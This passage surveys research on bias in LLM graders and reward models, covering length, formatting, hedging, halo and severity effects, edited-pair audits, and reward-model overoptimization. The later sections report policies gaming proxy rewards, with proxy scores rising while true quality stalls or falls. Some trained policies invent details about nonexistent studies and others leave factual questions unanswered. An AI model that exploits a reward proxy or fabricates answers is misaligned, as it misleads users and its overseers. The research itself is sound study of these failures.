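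The calculation requires an assumption about quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines the case in which every response has its own unknown quality. Suppose a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.0 in log-odds. The long answer might be better by 1.0, or it might be equally good and get a bonus of 1.0 for length, or the gap might be a mix of the two. Because each answer comes in only one length, every comparison fits all of these explanations equally well. The paper confirmed this with real LLM graders, where collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about how to divide the gap.

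A program can still print an estimate, because the usual method assumes that quality and length are unrelated and so attributes to length any effect that varies with it. AlpacaEval has more evidence for separating the two, since the same model writes both long and short responses, but its adjustment still assumes that a model's longer responses are no better than its shorter ones.

The correction helped or hurt depending on whether the assumption held. On one subset of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse response is deliberately the more attractive one, correcting GPT-4o-mini's choices for length and format raised its agreement with the right answers from 58% to 86%. This correction used the right answers to estimate the bias, so the result shows that the bias existed but not that a developer could remove it without labels. On SummEval, a set of summaries rated by people, longer summaries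 tended to be better. After correcting for length without labels, the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and the feature exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup.

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers first get trusted verdicts on a few pairs, then apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with those verdicts at least as well as the raw scores do. With ten or more trusted pairs, this check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials came from only 60 sets of answers and so can't rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. The check was also very cautious, approving the correction in only 59% of the cases where length was irrelevant, even with 40 trusted pairs. On test answers whose length was unrelated to their quality,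 the correction clearly helped five cheap graders, made no difference to most of the stronger ones and slightly hurt Claude Haiku 4.5.

Reward models show a similar trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tests a regression correction for length on the reward model FsfairX. On RM-Bench, the correction raised accuracy from 50% to 80% where the better response had the plainer style, but lowered it from 88% to 60% where the better response had the more elaborate style. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%. On RewardBench, the correction raised accuracy from 87% to 90%, but Chen and colleagues found that the preferred response there is usually the shorter one, so almost any penalty on length would help.

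Shinoda and colleagues instead propose changing the model's internals. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words copied from the question, then hold those neurons at their typical values. This mostly avoided the trade-off but had little effect, changing FsfairX's accuracy on either benchmark by about a tenth of a percentage point.

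### What Weon and Kang found when they subtracted style

Weon and Kang (2026) examine what residualization achieves in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*. Residualization means predicting each score from surface features alone and subtracting the prediction. They made each prediction with a regression fitted on other responses, so that no response influenced its own correction.

They began with computer code, where tests can establish correctness. For each of 353 short programming problems, they took a correct solution and made a buggy copy by changing one element, then made a commented copy of each. Comments don't affect how a program runs, which they confirmed by rerunning the tests. A public reward model from 2023 scored all four versions.

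| | Raw score | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward for comments on correct code | 0.083 | −0.041 |
| Extra reward for comments on buggy code | 0.154 | 0.035 |
| Reward for correctness, both versions terse | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Reward for correctness, both versions commented | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Prefers terse correct code to commented buggy code | 50.7% | 58.6% |
| Prefers commented correct code to terse buggy code | 61.5% | 55.0% |

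Adding comments to a buggy program raised its reward about as much as making it correct, so the model preferred terse correct code to commented buggy code only about half the time. Subtraction reduced the effect of comments by about 0.12, but Weon and Kang do not claim to have removed it, because the remaining estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small effect. Subtraction hardly changed the reward for correctness, because correct and buggy programs had comments equally often in this experiment and the subtracted part therefore contained almost no information about correctness. A developer can't expect that balance in ordinary data.

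Correcting for length alone made the bias worse, raising the bonus for descriptions on correct code from 0.08 to 0.62. The model rewarded a full description at the top of the program but penalized a single bare comment, and no adjustment for length can account for both. The full correction did not generalize to other comment styles either. Across three new styles, it overcorrected the effect of one, reduced the effect of another and amplified the effect of the third.

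Weon and Kang then turned to existing data sets, most of which test whether a model can tell which sentences answer a question. They trained a simple predictor on surface features, such as length and the number of words shared with the question, and collected the cases it got wrong into a "slice" where surface features are misleading. They measured agreement as the chance that a correct sentence outscores an incorrect one. On a set built from the SQuAD reading-comprehension data, for which they had fixed every step of the analysis in advance, subtraction raised agreement on the slice from 0.71 to 0.88 but lowered it across the whole set from 0.93 to 0.84. In every data set of this kind where agreement on the slice improved, overall agreement fell, and the ranking of sentences within a question got worse wherever they measured it.

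The gain on the slice is less impressive than it looks because the slice consists of cases where surface features favor the wrong answer. Subtracting those features tends to help there even if the score never depended on them. In a simulation where the score did not depend on them, agreement on the slice rose from 0.90 to 0.99 while overall agreement fell from 0.97 to 0.75. A developer also can't apply the correction only to the slice, because identifying those cases requires the right answers.

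In another experiment, Weon and Kang entangled quality with style by choosing samples in which correct programs were increasingly likely to have comments, without changing the programs themselves. Three LLM graders that had ranked the programs well continued to do so. Subtraction did no harm when comments and correctness were unrelated, but when the two always went together, it reduced the graders' success at picking the correct program by 27 to 33 percentage points. The usual warning signs also grew stronger. Surface features appeared to explain up to 71% of the variation in one grader's scores, although it had shown no overall preference for comments. A developer who relied on that figure alone would have applied the correction and made a good grader worse.

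Their protocol limits what a developer may report:

| Evidence | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| Paired edits that leave correctness unchanged | How far subtraction reduced that format effect, for that style of edit |
| Surface features predict quality too poorly to define a slice | No usable slice |
| The score barely depends on the features, or does about as well on the slice | Adjustment refused |
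| The gain on the slice is not clearly above zero | No gain established |
| The gain on the slice is clearly above zero | The gain, always with the change in overall agreement beside it |

Under the protocol, none of these outcomes allows a developer to call the adjusted score more valid or to use it in place of the raw one. Developers should also reject the adjustment if there is outside evidence that quality and style are entangled. The protocol can't detect entanglement on its own, and in simulations some harmful adjustments passed every preliminary check. These results may matter less for newer graders. On one question-answering set, surface features explained 31% and 36% of the variation in two older models' scores but only 3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Weon and Kang tested only three current models, and only for effects a linear regression can detect.

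### Whether the feature belongs to the job

All these methods require someone to decide beforehand whether a feature is part of quality. In the question-answering data, most of the gain on the slice came from subtracting word overlap with the question. A sentence that repeats the question's words may only look relevant, or it may repeat them because it answers the question. Weon and Kang say that no statistic from such data can determine which is the case.

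A job analysis can show whether a feature such as length gets too much credit, or at least give reasons that other people can check. Suppose long medication answers score 0.3 points higher on average than short ones. The question about taking cetirizine with food needs only one sentence, so a long answer doesn't deserve the extra points. A longer answer about missed contraceptive pills may deserve them because it covers more of what the specification requires. Subtracting 0.3 points from the long answers to both questions would fix one error and create another. The chain should estimate the effect separately for each kind of question and adjust only for features that the specification lists as permitted but unscored.

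The specification also determines what the quality rating must include. If the pharmacists' form has no line about false certainty, an overconfident answer and a suitably cautious one can get the same rating. A grader that gave them the same score would then show no bias in either regression, even though false certainty is harmful under the specification. The tone feature to test is confidence beyond what the evidence supports, which a pharmacist has to judge.

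The pharmacists' classification could be wrong, and it doesn't estimate how much a feature raises the grader's score. It also can't separate the effect of a feature from the effect of quality when the two almost always occur together. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the response designed to be better was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. Even if every expert agreed that length should not affect the score, those comparisons could not show how much it did.

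### Halo and severity in LLM raters

Style can affect ratings that should be separate, because a rater's overall impression of an answer spreads to each of them. Psychologists call this halo. A pharmacist impressed by an answer's assured tone might give it higher marks for identifying the medicine, explaining the interaction and giving the storage instruction, even though tone is irrelevant to all three. The statistical sign of halo is that ratings on different criteria correlate more strongly than the answers' real qualities can explain.

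The main evidence on halo in LLM graders comes from essay scoring. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models from four providers score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, each on five competencies. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already rated. Each model scored every essay at least three times. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

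The largest difference between the models was in severity, a rater's general tendency to give low or high scores. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below. Yet every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference in scores doesn't affect a correlation. On the English essays, the average scores of the two trained raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

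Constant severity doesn't affect best-of-n, because it shifts every response's score equally, but it matters a great deal when there is a passing score. With a passing score of 600, 56% of all essays were passed by the human scores but failed by one of the harshest models. Adjusting that model's average to match 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that the human scores had failed.

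Changes in a grader's severity can also distort the regressions described above. All five model updates or replacements that Sunkavalli tested changed severity, by as much as 133 points. If the chain switched to a more lenient version of its grader just as its assistant began writing longer answers, the grader would appear to reward length in the combined data. The chain should analyze each version separately or rescore all the answers with a single version.

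To measure halo, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each competency score from the essay's overall quality, the rater's severity and the competency's difficulty. Halo is the average correlation among the parts of the scores that the model leaves unexplained. It averaged 0.26 for the LLM graders on the Portuguese essays, compared with 0.15 for trained people on two of the English essay sets. Sunkavalli had set a margin of 0.10 in advance but had not specified how many graders had to exceed it. The difference between the two figures exceeded the margin by only 0.016, and only five of the 12 LLM graders exceeded it individually. The two figures also came from different essays, languages and scoring forms.

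When Sunkavalli then had the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the trained raters and analyzed all the scores together, the result reversed.

| Essay set | Median halo, LLM graders | Halo, the two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone trained rater on either set. The human raters' halo figures had been between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analyzed them without the models, so the measure depends heavily on which other raters are included. The later comparison is fairer, but Sunkavalli chose to run it after seeing the original result and regards the question as unresolved. For now, there is no good evidence that LLM graders show more halo than trained people, and halo figures from different studies are not comparable.

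Halo also doesn't show what caused the shared impression, and Sunkavalli did not test whether it was style. The pharmacy chain could test for tone by checking each criterion separately. For example, among answers that fail to name the interaction, it could compare how often the grader wrongly credits confident answers and hesitant ones, then do the same for answers that omit storage instructions. If the grader wrongly credits confident answers more often on every criterion, tone is a likely source of the halo.

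One remedy is to have the grader score each criterion in a separate request. When Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper models on 125 essays, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. But the grader still reads the whole answer each time, so a confident tone could raise the answer's score on each criterion.

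## Changing one feature of a response and scoring it again

The pharmacy chain can test for the effect of tone more directly. It takes an answer that warns a patient not to combine two medicines, writes a second version that gives the same advice more confidently, and has the grader score both. If the original scores 6.8 and the confident version scores 7.3, the confident tone added half a point for that answer. The average difference over a few hundred answers estimates how much the grader rewards a confident tone.

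Edited pairs avoid the main problem with the regressions, which can't separate the effects of style and quality when the two vary together. In a good edited pair, only the style differs, so a consistent gap in scores must come from the style. Unlike a correlation between scores and outcomes, the test establishes cause, and it needs no outcome data. It is also cheap. For *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each.

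As with the regressions, the chain should look at each kind of question separately, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average.

### When a rewrite changes too much

Software can make some edits exactly, such as removing bold text or repeating a paragraph. Changing an answer's tone means rewriting it, usually with a language model, and the model may also correct spelling and grammar or drop a detail. The difference in scores then includes the effects of these other changes.

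Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to change how each review started and nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the typos anyway. For one review, a reward model gave these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
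| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, but the typos account for the whole difference. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero, because GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both. Across the full set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

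RATE applies this comparison to any feature that a model can add or remove. For a response that already has the feature, the effect is

score(feature removed, then restored) − score(feature removed)

and for a response that lacks it, the effect is

score(feature added) − score(feature added, then removed)

The two averages can differ, so Reber and colleagues report them separately as well as together. A developer who plans to train on the scores should look mainly at the average for responses that lack the feature, since a policy could raise its score by adding it.

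Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Typos satisfy the first assumption if GPT-4o corrects them in both directions. Length may well violate it. A model asked to lengthen an answer about missed contraceptive pills might add a useful warning, then delete it when asked to shorten the answer again. The longer version would deserve its higher score, and rewriting twice would not cancel the difference. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for a good rewrite, and they judge quality by reading samples.

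They also compared double rewrites with the simpler method of comparing the average scores of long and short responses in existing data, which gave much larger effects for length. Developers had built one of the reward models to reduce several biases in another, FsfairX, including its preference for length. Double rewrites showed a smaller improvement over FsfairX than the simple averages did. Reber and colleagues conclude that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from the way people measured it.

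### Deciding whether the score should change

Even a perfect edit shows only how the score changes. To call the change an error, a developer needs to know how the score should change, and that depends on the job. The medication specification gives an answer for each of these edits:

| Patient's question | Edit to the answer | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with warfarin | Change "may raise the risk of bleeding" to "raises the risk of bleeding" | Rise |
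| Ashwagandha with an antidepressant | Delete "few trials have tested this" | Fall |
| How to store tablets | Turn the paragraph into bullet points | Stay the same |
| Swollen lips after a new tablet | Move "call an ambulance" from the start to the end | Fall |
| Missed methotrexate tablet | Change "once a week" to "once a day" | Fall sharply |

The first two edits both remove a hedge, but one corrects an error and the other creates one. In a chat about naming a dog, "Biscuit might suit her" and "Biscuit suits her" are equally good, so removing the hedge should not change the score. A developer who averaged the effect of hedging over all three questions would learn very little.

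Without a job analysis, researchers can ask people which version they prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE to make pairs that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature, then compared the majority with the choices of four reward models and three LLM graders. The reward models and people both usually preferred the version with a list, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The LLM graders chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

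The votes are a better standard than assuming that every effect is an error, but they are still preferences. Most of the voters were crowd workers, who can't say whether a list helps a patient take the right dose. Under the medication specification, a grader shouldn't reward lists at all, even if people like them. The edits also changed more than style. In the paper's example, the lengthened version of an answer about exercise adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of the stress hormone cortisol. A grader might reasonably prefer it for the added detail.

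Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on new pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But it rose for lists (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and flattery (from 40.6% to 44.4%), which the reward models had not favored more than people did. So training on edited pairs can create a bias if the developer hasn't first worked out which way the score should move.

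### Testing 26 reward models

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models, a few of them general language models acting as graders, with ten kinds of edit. Five add noise to the user's message, such as typos or a random web link. The other five restyle the responses by swapping in synonyms, adding length, adding formatting, translating the text, or combining the last three.

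For each pair of responses, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into the model's confidence in the better response, before and after the edit. The main statistic is a paired Cohen's d:

d = average fall in confidence / standard deviation of the falls

An average fall of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives a d of 0.25. If the edit had no systematic effect, rises and falls of the same size would be equally likely. To test for chance, they therefore randomly reversed the signs of the score changes many times and counted how often the result was at least as extreme as the real one. They also adjusted for testing ten edits at once.

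A large d means that confidence fell consistently, not necessarily that many choices changed. If confidence fell by about 0.01 on almost every pair, d could be 1 or more while nearly every ranking stayed the same.

Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 models failed on general chat questions. Restyling the responses hurt the models more than adding noise to the message, and the models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. On chat, translation significantly reduced confidence for 22 models, synonyms for 20, added formatting for nine, and added length for four.

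The drops in confidence after synonym substitution and translation may not all be errors. The paper describes both edits as altering the "semantic core" of a response, and confidence should fall if an edit makes the better response worse. For example, replacing "avoid ibuprofen" with "limit ibuprofen" would turn a safe answer for a warfarin patient into a dangerous one. A developer would need pharmacists to check the edited answers before blaming the reward model.

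The small number of failures on length is also weak evidence that these models don't reward length. The paper defines the test as applying the edit to both responses in a pair. If a model gave every longer response two extra points, both scores would rise by two and its confidence would not change. To measure a bonus for length, a developer has to lengthen only one of the responses.

Zang and colleagues also used ten of the reward models to train policies, once under normal conditions and once with similar edits to the training prompts and responses. The edits tended to hurt policies more when their reward models had done worse in the audit, with a rank correlation of −0.881. But the researchers had chosen five low-risk and five high-risk models, and leaving out the middle usually strengthens a correlation.

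### Confident tone and hedging

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested hedging with a very simple edit. They took questions with known answers and began some of the answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four possible responses in this order:

1. Correct and direct
2. Correct and hedged
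3. Wrong and hedged
4. Wrong and direct

All five reward models tested preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer by 22.6% on average. These errors would matter in almost any job, because the hedge led the models to prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

The ranking assumes that the question has a settled answer. An answer about ashwagandha and antidepressants that expressed no doubt would be more direct but wrong. Fein and colleagues did not test questions without settled answers.

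They also used the edited pairs to repair the reward models. They averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between hedged and direct versions, then removed that component before the model calculated its score. This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and left their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. In a similar test of length, several newer reward models whose developers had already tried to remove a preference for long responses chose the correct solution to a mathematics problem less often when it was long.

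The best evidence on LLM graders comes from scientific peer review. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in a more confident and a less confident style, with instructions to preserve the content. Six language models then reviewed each version separately. Each model scored the confident version higher between 1.3 and 7.0 times as often as it scored the less confident version higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the largest effect. It would have accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of the papers, and only the less confident version for 2.8%.

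This looks more like a penalty for heavy hedging than a reward for confidence. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. When the researchers added only hedges to the confident versions, all three reviewers they tested gave lower scores. Removing emphatic words such as "clearly" had a smaller effect and was significant for only one reviewer.

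Macharla Vasu and colleagues also checked a negative result. A second pair of rewrites imitated native and non-native English writing, and none of the six reviewers showed a significant preference. The edits might have been too subtle to detect, so the researchers told three of the reviewers to give substantial weight to style. Those three then preferred the native version 2.2 to 6.8 times as often. A developer who finds no effect of tone can introduce a bias in the same way to check whether the test would have detected one.

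It is less certain that the hedged papers kept their content. On one measure of factual consistency with the original, where 1 is perfect, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hedged ones 0.895. The hedged versions' score rose to 0.935 after the researchers removed the hedging and emphatic words, so the hedges account for part of the gap. In the paper's example, "while preserving" the research content becomes "while seeking to preserve" it. This turns a claim of success into a claim of an attempt, which a reviewer could fairly score lower. Pharmacists would need to check edited medication answers for the same kind of change.

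### Why harmless edits are only half the test

A grader's score has to change when an edit changes the correct verdict, and stay the same when it doesn't. A grader that gives every medication answer a 7 would pass any test that varies only tone, length or formatting, but it would also give a 7 to an answer that wrongly tells a patient to take methotrexate daily.

Chen and colleagues measured both for seven LLM graders, which had to judge whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. The harmless edits changed the formatting, made the wording more formal or reordered the clauses. The other edits made the claim too broad, such as by changing "some patients" to "all patients", or too strong, such as by changing "may reduce" to "reduces". Three people compared the versions without knowing which was edited, and the researchers kept an edit only if at least two of the three agreed it had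 the intended effect. That left 96 harmless edits and 246 that changed the correct verdict.

The researchers converted each grader's numerical grades into verdicts, using a separate cutoff for each grader. To make the comparison fair, they chose cutoffs at which every grader's verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

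The two figures need to be read together. The grader that gives everything a 7 would get 100% on harmless edits and 0% on the rest, while one that changed its verdict after every edit would get 0% and 100%. The 31.9% shows some real sensitivity because the same graders changed their verdicts after only 5.5% of harmless edits. If both rates had been about 32%, the changes could have been random. The measure counts any change of verdict, so a developer should also check that the score moved in the right direction.

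The seven graders differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to 56% of the edits that mattered and Llama 4 Scout to 9%. On average, the graders responded to 38.3% of the edits that made a claim broader and 26.2% of those that made it stronger. All seven showed this gap, though for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.3 percentage points. But the graders responded to the removal of a stated condition, which makes a claim stronger, more often than to two of the four kinds of broadening.

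The graders were worst at detecting a missing hedge, which changed their verdicts only 21% of the time. This is compatible with the peer-review study, in which hedges clearly affected scores, because those reviewers were judging a whole paper with hedges throughout, while these graders were judging whether one sentence matched its evidence. Both errors favor overconfident text. A medication grader that behaved the same way would mark down answers full of hedges and usually miss the deletion of the one hedge that the evidence requires.

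Chen and colleagues also had trouble making harmless edits. They had planned to add hedges, then realized that a hedge changes how strong a claim is. When they asked a model to pad sentences without changing the meaning, it inserted phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. For 67% of 46 padded claims, most annotators thought that one version claimed more than the evidence supported. Software that blocked such phrases cut this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more fully changes the claim. The researchers therefore dropped both edits that added length, so the 94.5% does not cover length. The abstract reports that telling a model to be accurate has opposite effects on breadth and strength, but the researchers had not yet run that experiment.

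### A scorer for a situational judgment test

Personnel testing also uses a version of this diagnostic. Employers and professional schools select people partly with situational judgment tests, which describe a problem, such as two project leaders arguing over a schedule, and ask what the person would do. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) studied an automatic scorer for a test of this kind that gives students feedback on skills such as collaboration. An LLM identifies relevant features in each response, and a regression turns them into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan edited 545 responses and scored them again.

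| Edit | Average score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Repeat the whole response | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Restate the scenario, adding 77% to the length | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Pair the response with another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Pair the response with a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

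In an earlier study of an older kind of scorer, repeating a response raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale, so the small fall here is an improvement. The last two rows test whether the score changes when it should. A scorer that mainly rewarded fluent writing would have given the mismatched responses nearly the same scores as before. The stock sentence raised scores slightly, which matters because test takers can memorize one.

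Walsh and Ivan's interpretation depends on what the test is for. They treat spelling, vocabulary and organization as irrelevant because the test measures how people work with others, although all three would count in a language test. By that standard, repeating a response should not have changed its score, so the 0.29-point drop is a small error. In the medication example, a drop could be correct because repetition can make the instruction harder to find.

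Spelling errors barely changed scores until the researchers had altered about 30% of the characters, when the text was hardly legible. Reading level had a small effect. Versions that GPT-5 mini rewrote at about a third-grade level averaged 2.89, and those at about a thirteenth-grade level averaged 3.22. Simplifying a response may also have removed some content, since the simplest versions were the shortest. The study covers a single scorer, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test.

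### Features nobody thought to test

Editing a response shows only the effects of features someone has thought to change. A list taken from research on graders would include length, formatting, flattery and tone, but probably not whether the advice to call an ambulance comes first. The pharmacists' critical incidents would add that feature to the list, but they would not reveal a grader's quirks that are unrelated to the job, such as a preference for answers that mention the patient's question in the first line.

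*RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for such quirks automatically. It checks which response a reward model scores higher in each of 50 pairs and generates possible explanations for each choice. It keeps an explanation only if the reward model's choice differed from the human choice and if edits in both directions confirm that the feature affects the score. GPT-5.5 then filters and combines these explanations into a list of potential biases.

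Listing only features on which the reward model and people disagree leaves out many features that deserve their reward, but it can also leave out biases that the reward model learned from people. If human raters also preferred padded answers, padding would not be listed. The pharmacy chain could use pharmacists' checks instead of the human preferences. It should also choose pairs that cover every important task in the job analysis, because 50 pairs drawn at random might include no emergencies.

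## What happens when a model is trained against the grader

The regressions and edited pairs test a grader on existing answers, but the answers change once the pharmacy chain selects or trains on the scores. A formula from personnel psychology predicts the effect of mild selection fairly well. It is much less reliable for a long training run, and the evidence there comes from experiments that track a policy as its scores rise.

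### What selection gains

An employer who hires the highest scorers wants to know how much better they will work than people picked at random. Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, derives the answer from the validity coefficient:

average quality of those selected = validity × average score of those selected

Both averages are in standard deviations above the mean of the whole pool. The formula assumes that average quality rises linearly with the score.

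Best-of-n selects answers in the same way that a hiring test selects applicants. If the scores of answers to a question follow a normal distribution, the highest of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the grader has a validity of 0.5, the quality of the chosen answer is on average 0.5 × 1.77, or 0.88, standard deviations above the mean. With a perfect grader, the gain would be the full 1.77. Brogden therefore interprets a validity coefficient as the share of the possible gain that a test achieves.

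The same arithmetic applies to any feature that correlates with the score. If scores correlate 0.3 with length, the winner is 0.53 standard deviations longer than average, or about 32 words if the standard deviation is 60 words. The extra length isn't necessarily a fault, because if quality also correlates 0.3 with length, a perfect grader would pick answers that are just as long.

| Answers per question | Average top score | Gain in quality (validity 0.5) | Gain in length (correlation 0.3) |
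|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.97 |

Going from 16 answers to 1,000 takes about 62 times as much compute and adds 0.74 standard deviations of quality. Cabrera and Raju (2001), in *Utility Analysis*, describe the standard way employers weigh a similar tradeoff, which is to convert the gain into money and subtract the cost of testing. They note that the best applicants sometimes turn down the job, so the real gain is smaller than the formula predicts. In best-of-n, the top-scoring answer is always available, so in this respect the formula suits best-of-n better than hiring.

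In the table, quality always rises with more selection. When validity is positive, the formula can never predict that optimizing the score harder will make answers worse.

### Why quality can fall while the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that a policy's score from a reward model can keep rising after the quality of its responses starts to fall. Later researchers have widely adopted their method. Detecting the fall requires a better measure of quality than the score itself. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's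 scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original policy's. For best-of-n it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score in best-of-n followed

gold gain = d(α − βd)

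Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with up to 1,000 answers per question, then tested it with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with ln d in place of the second d. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

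Random error in the proxy can't produce the fall in quality. If a score is quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores also selects for noise, so quality rises less than the score, as in Brogden's formula, but it still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

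The pharmacy chain could have this problem even with a good validity study. Suppose the study's answers ran from 40 to 160 words, and the longer ones were better because they covered more of the specification. Training then lengthens the assistant's answers to 400 words, and the advice to call an ambulance comes after three paragraphs on side effects. The study's coefficient is not evidence about 400-word answers because the study didn't include any.

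More preference data allows more optimization, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats training as choosing among normally distributed draws with noisy information about which is best. In its theory, the largest possible gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises that maximum by about 12% if all of them are relevant, and by about 22% if one in a hundred is. The paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters, closely fit the predicted pattern.

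Both studies use a reward model as the outcome criterion, so if the gold model and the proxy both favor long answers, the gap between their curves will not reveal that shared bias. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup does not measure any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want.

### How much of the gain is real

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, borrow a term from economics, where rent is income that a firm gets without producing anything of matching value. They put proxy and gold scores on the same scale, in standard deviations, and define

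rent = proxy score − gold score

They also report the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score doesn't match. If training raises the proxy score by 2.0 and the gold score by 1.2, that share is 40%. Their policies and proxies had between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the gold score was the average of two larger reward models.

Before training, the proxies' scores correlated about 0.71 with the gold score, so Brogden's formula predicts that 71% of any gain will be real and 29% rent. For best-of-n with about 150 answers per question, rent made up 24% to 37% of the gain across the four combinations of policy and proxy, with an average of 31%. The close match is partly luck, since the 0.71 may include differences between questions, which don't affect the choice among answers to one question. By the end of reinforcement learning, rent had grown to between 41% and 66% of the gain.

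Reinforcement learning became worse only later in training. In one run, rent was 7% of the gain after 50 updates, less than the formula predicts, and 39% after 600. The gold score stopped improving at about update 370, while the proxy score kept rising. By the end, the policies had reached KL divergences of 112 to 261. Best-of-n would need roughly 10^49 answers per question to reach 112, so no developer could have previewed these responses by sampling from the original policy.

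The gold scores leveled off instead of falling as they had for Gao and colleagues. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for moving the policy far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues had mostly trained without one, and found that adding it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

#### Equal accuracy, different failures

Wang and colleagues trained policies against two proxies with the same accuracy, 79.8%, and nearly the same correlation with the gold score. One proxy started from Qwen and the other from Llama, and both learned from comparisons in the same pool. Qwen learned faster, so the researchers gave its proxy 3,000 comparisons and Llama's 20,000 to make the two equally accurate. The researchers asked the trained policies about studies, laws and novels that don't exist, and separately asked them ordinary factual questions.

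| Policy | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 10% |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen, trained on Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% |
| Llama, trained on Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained on Llama proxy | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, trained on Llama proxy | 30% | 98% |

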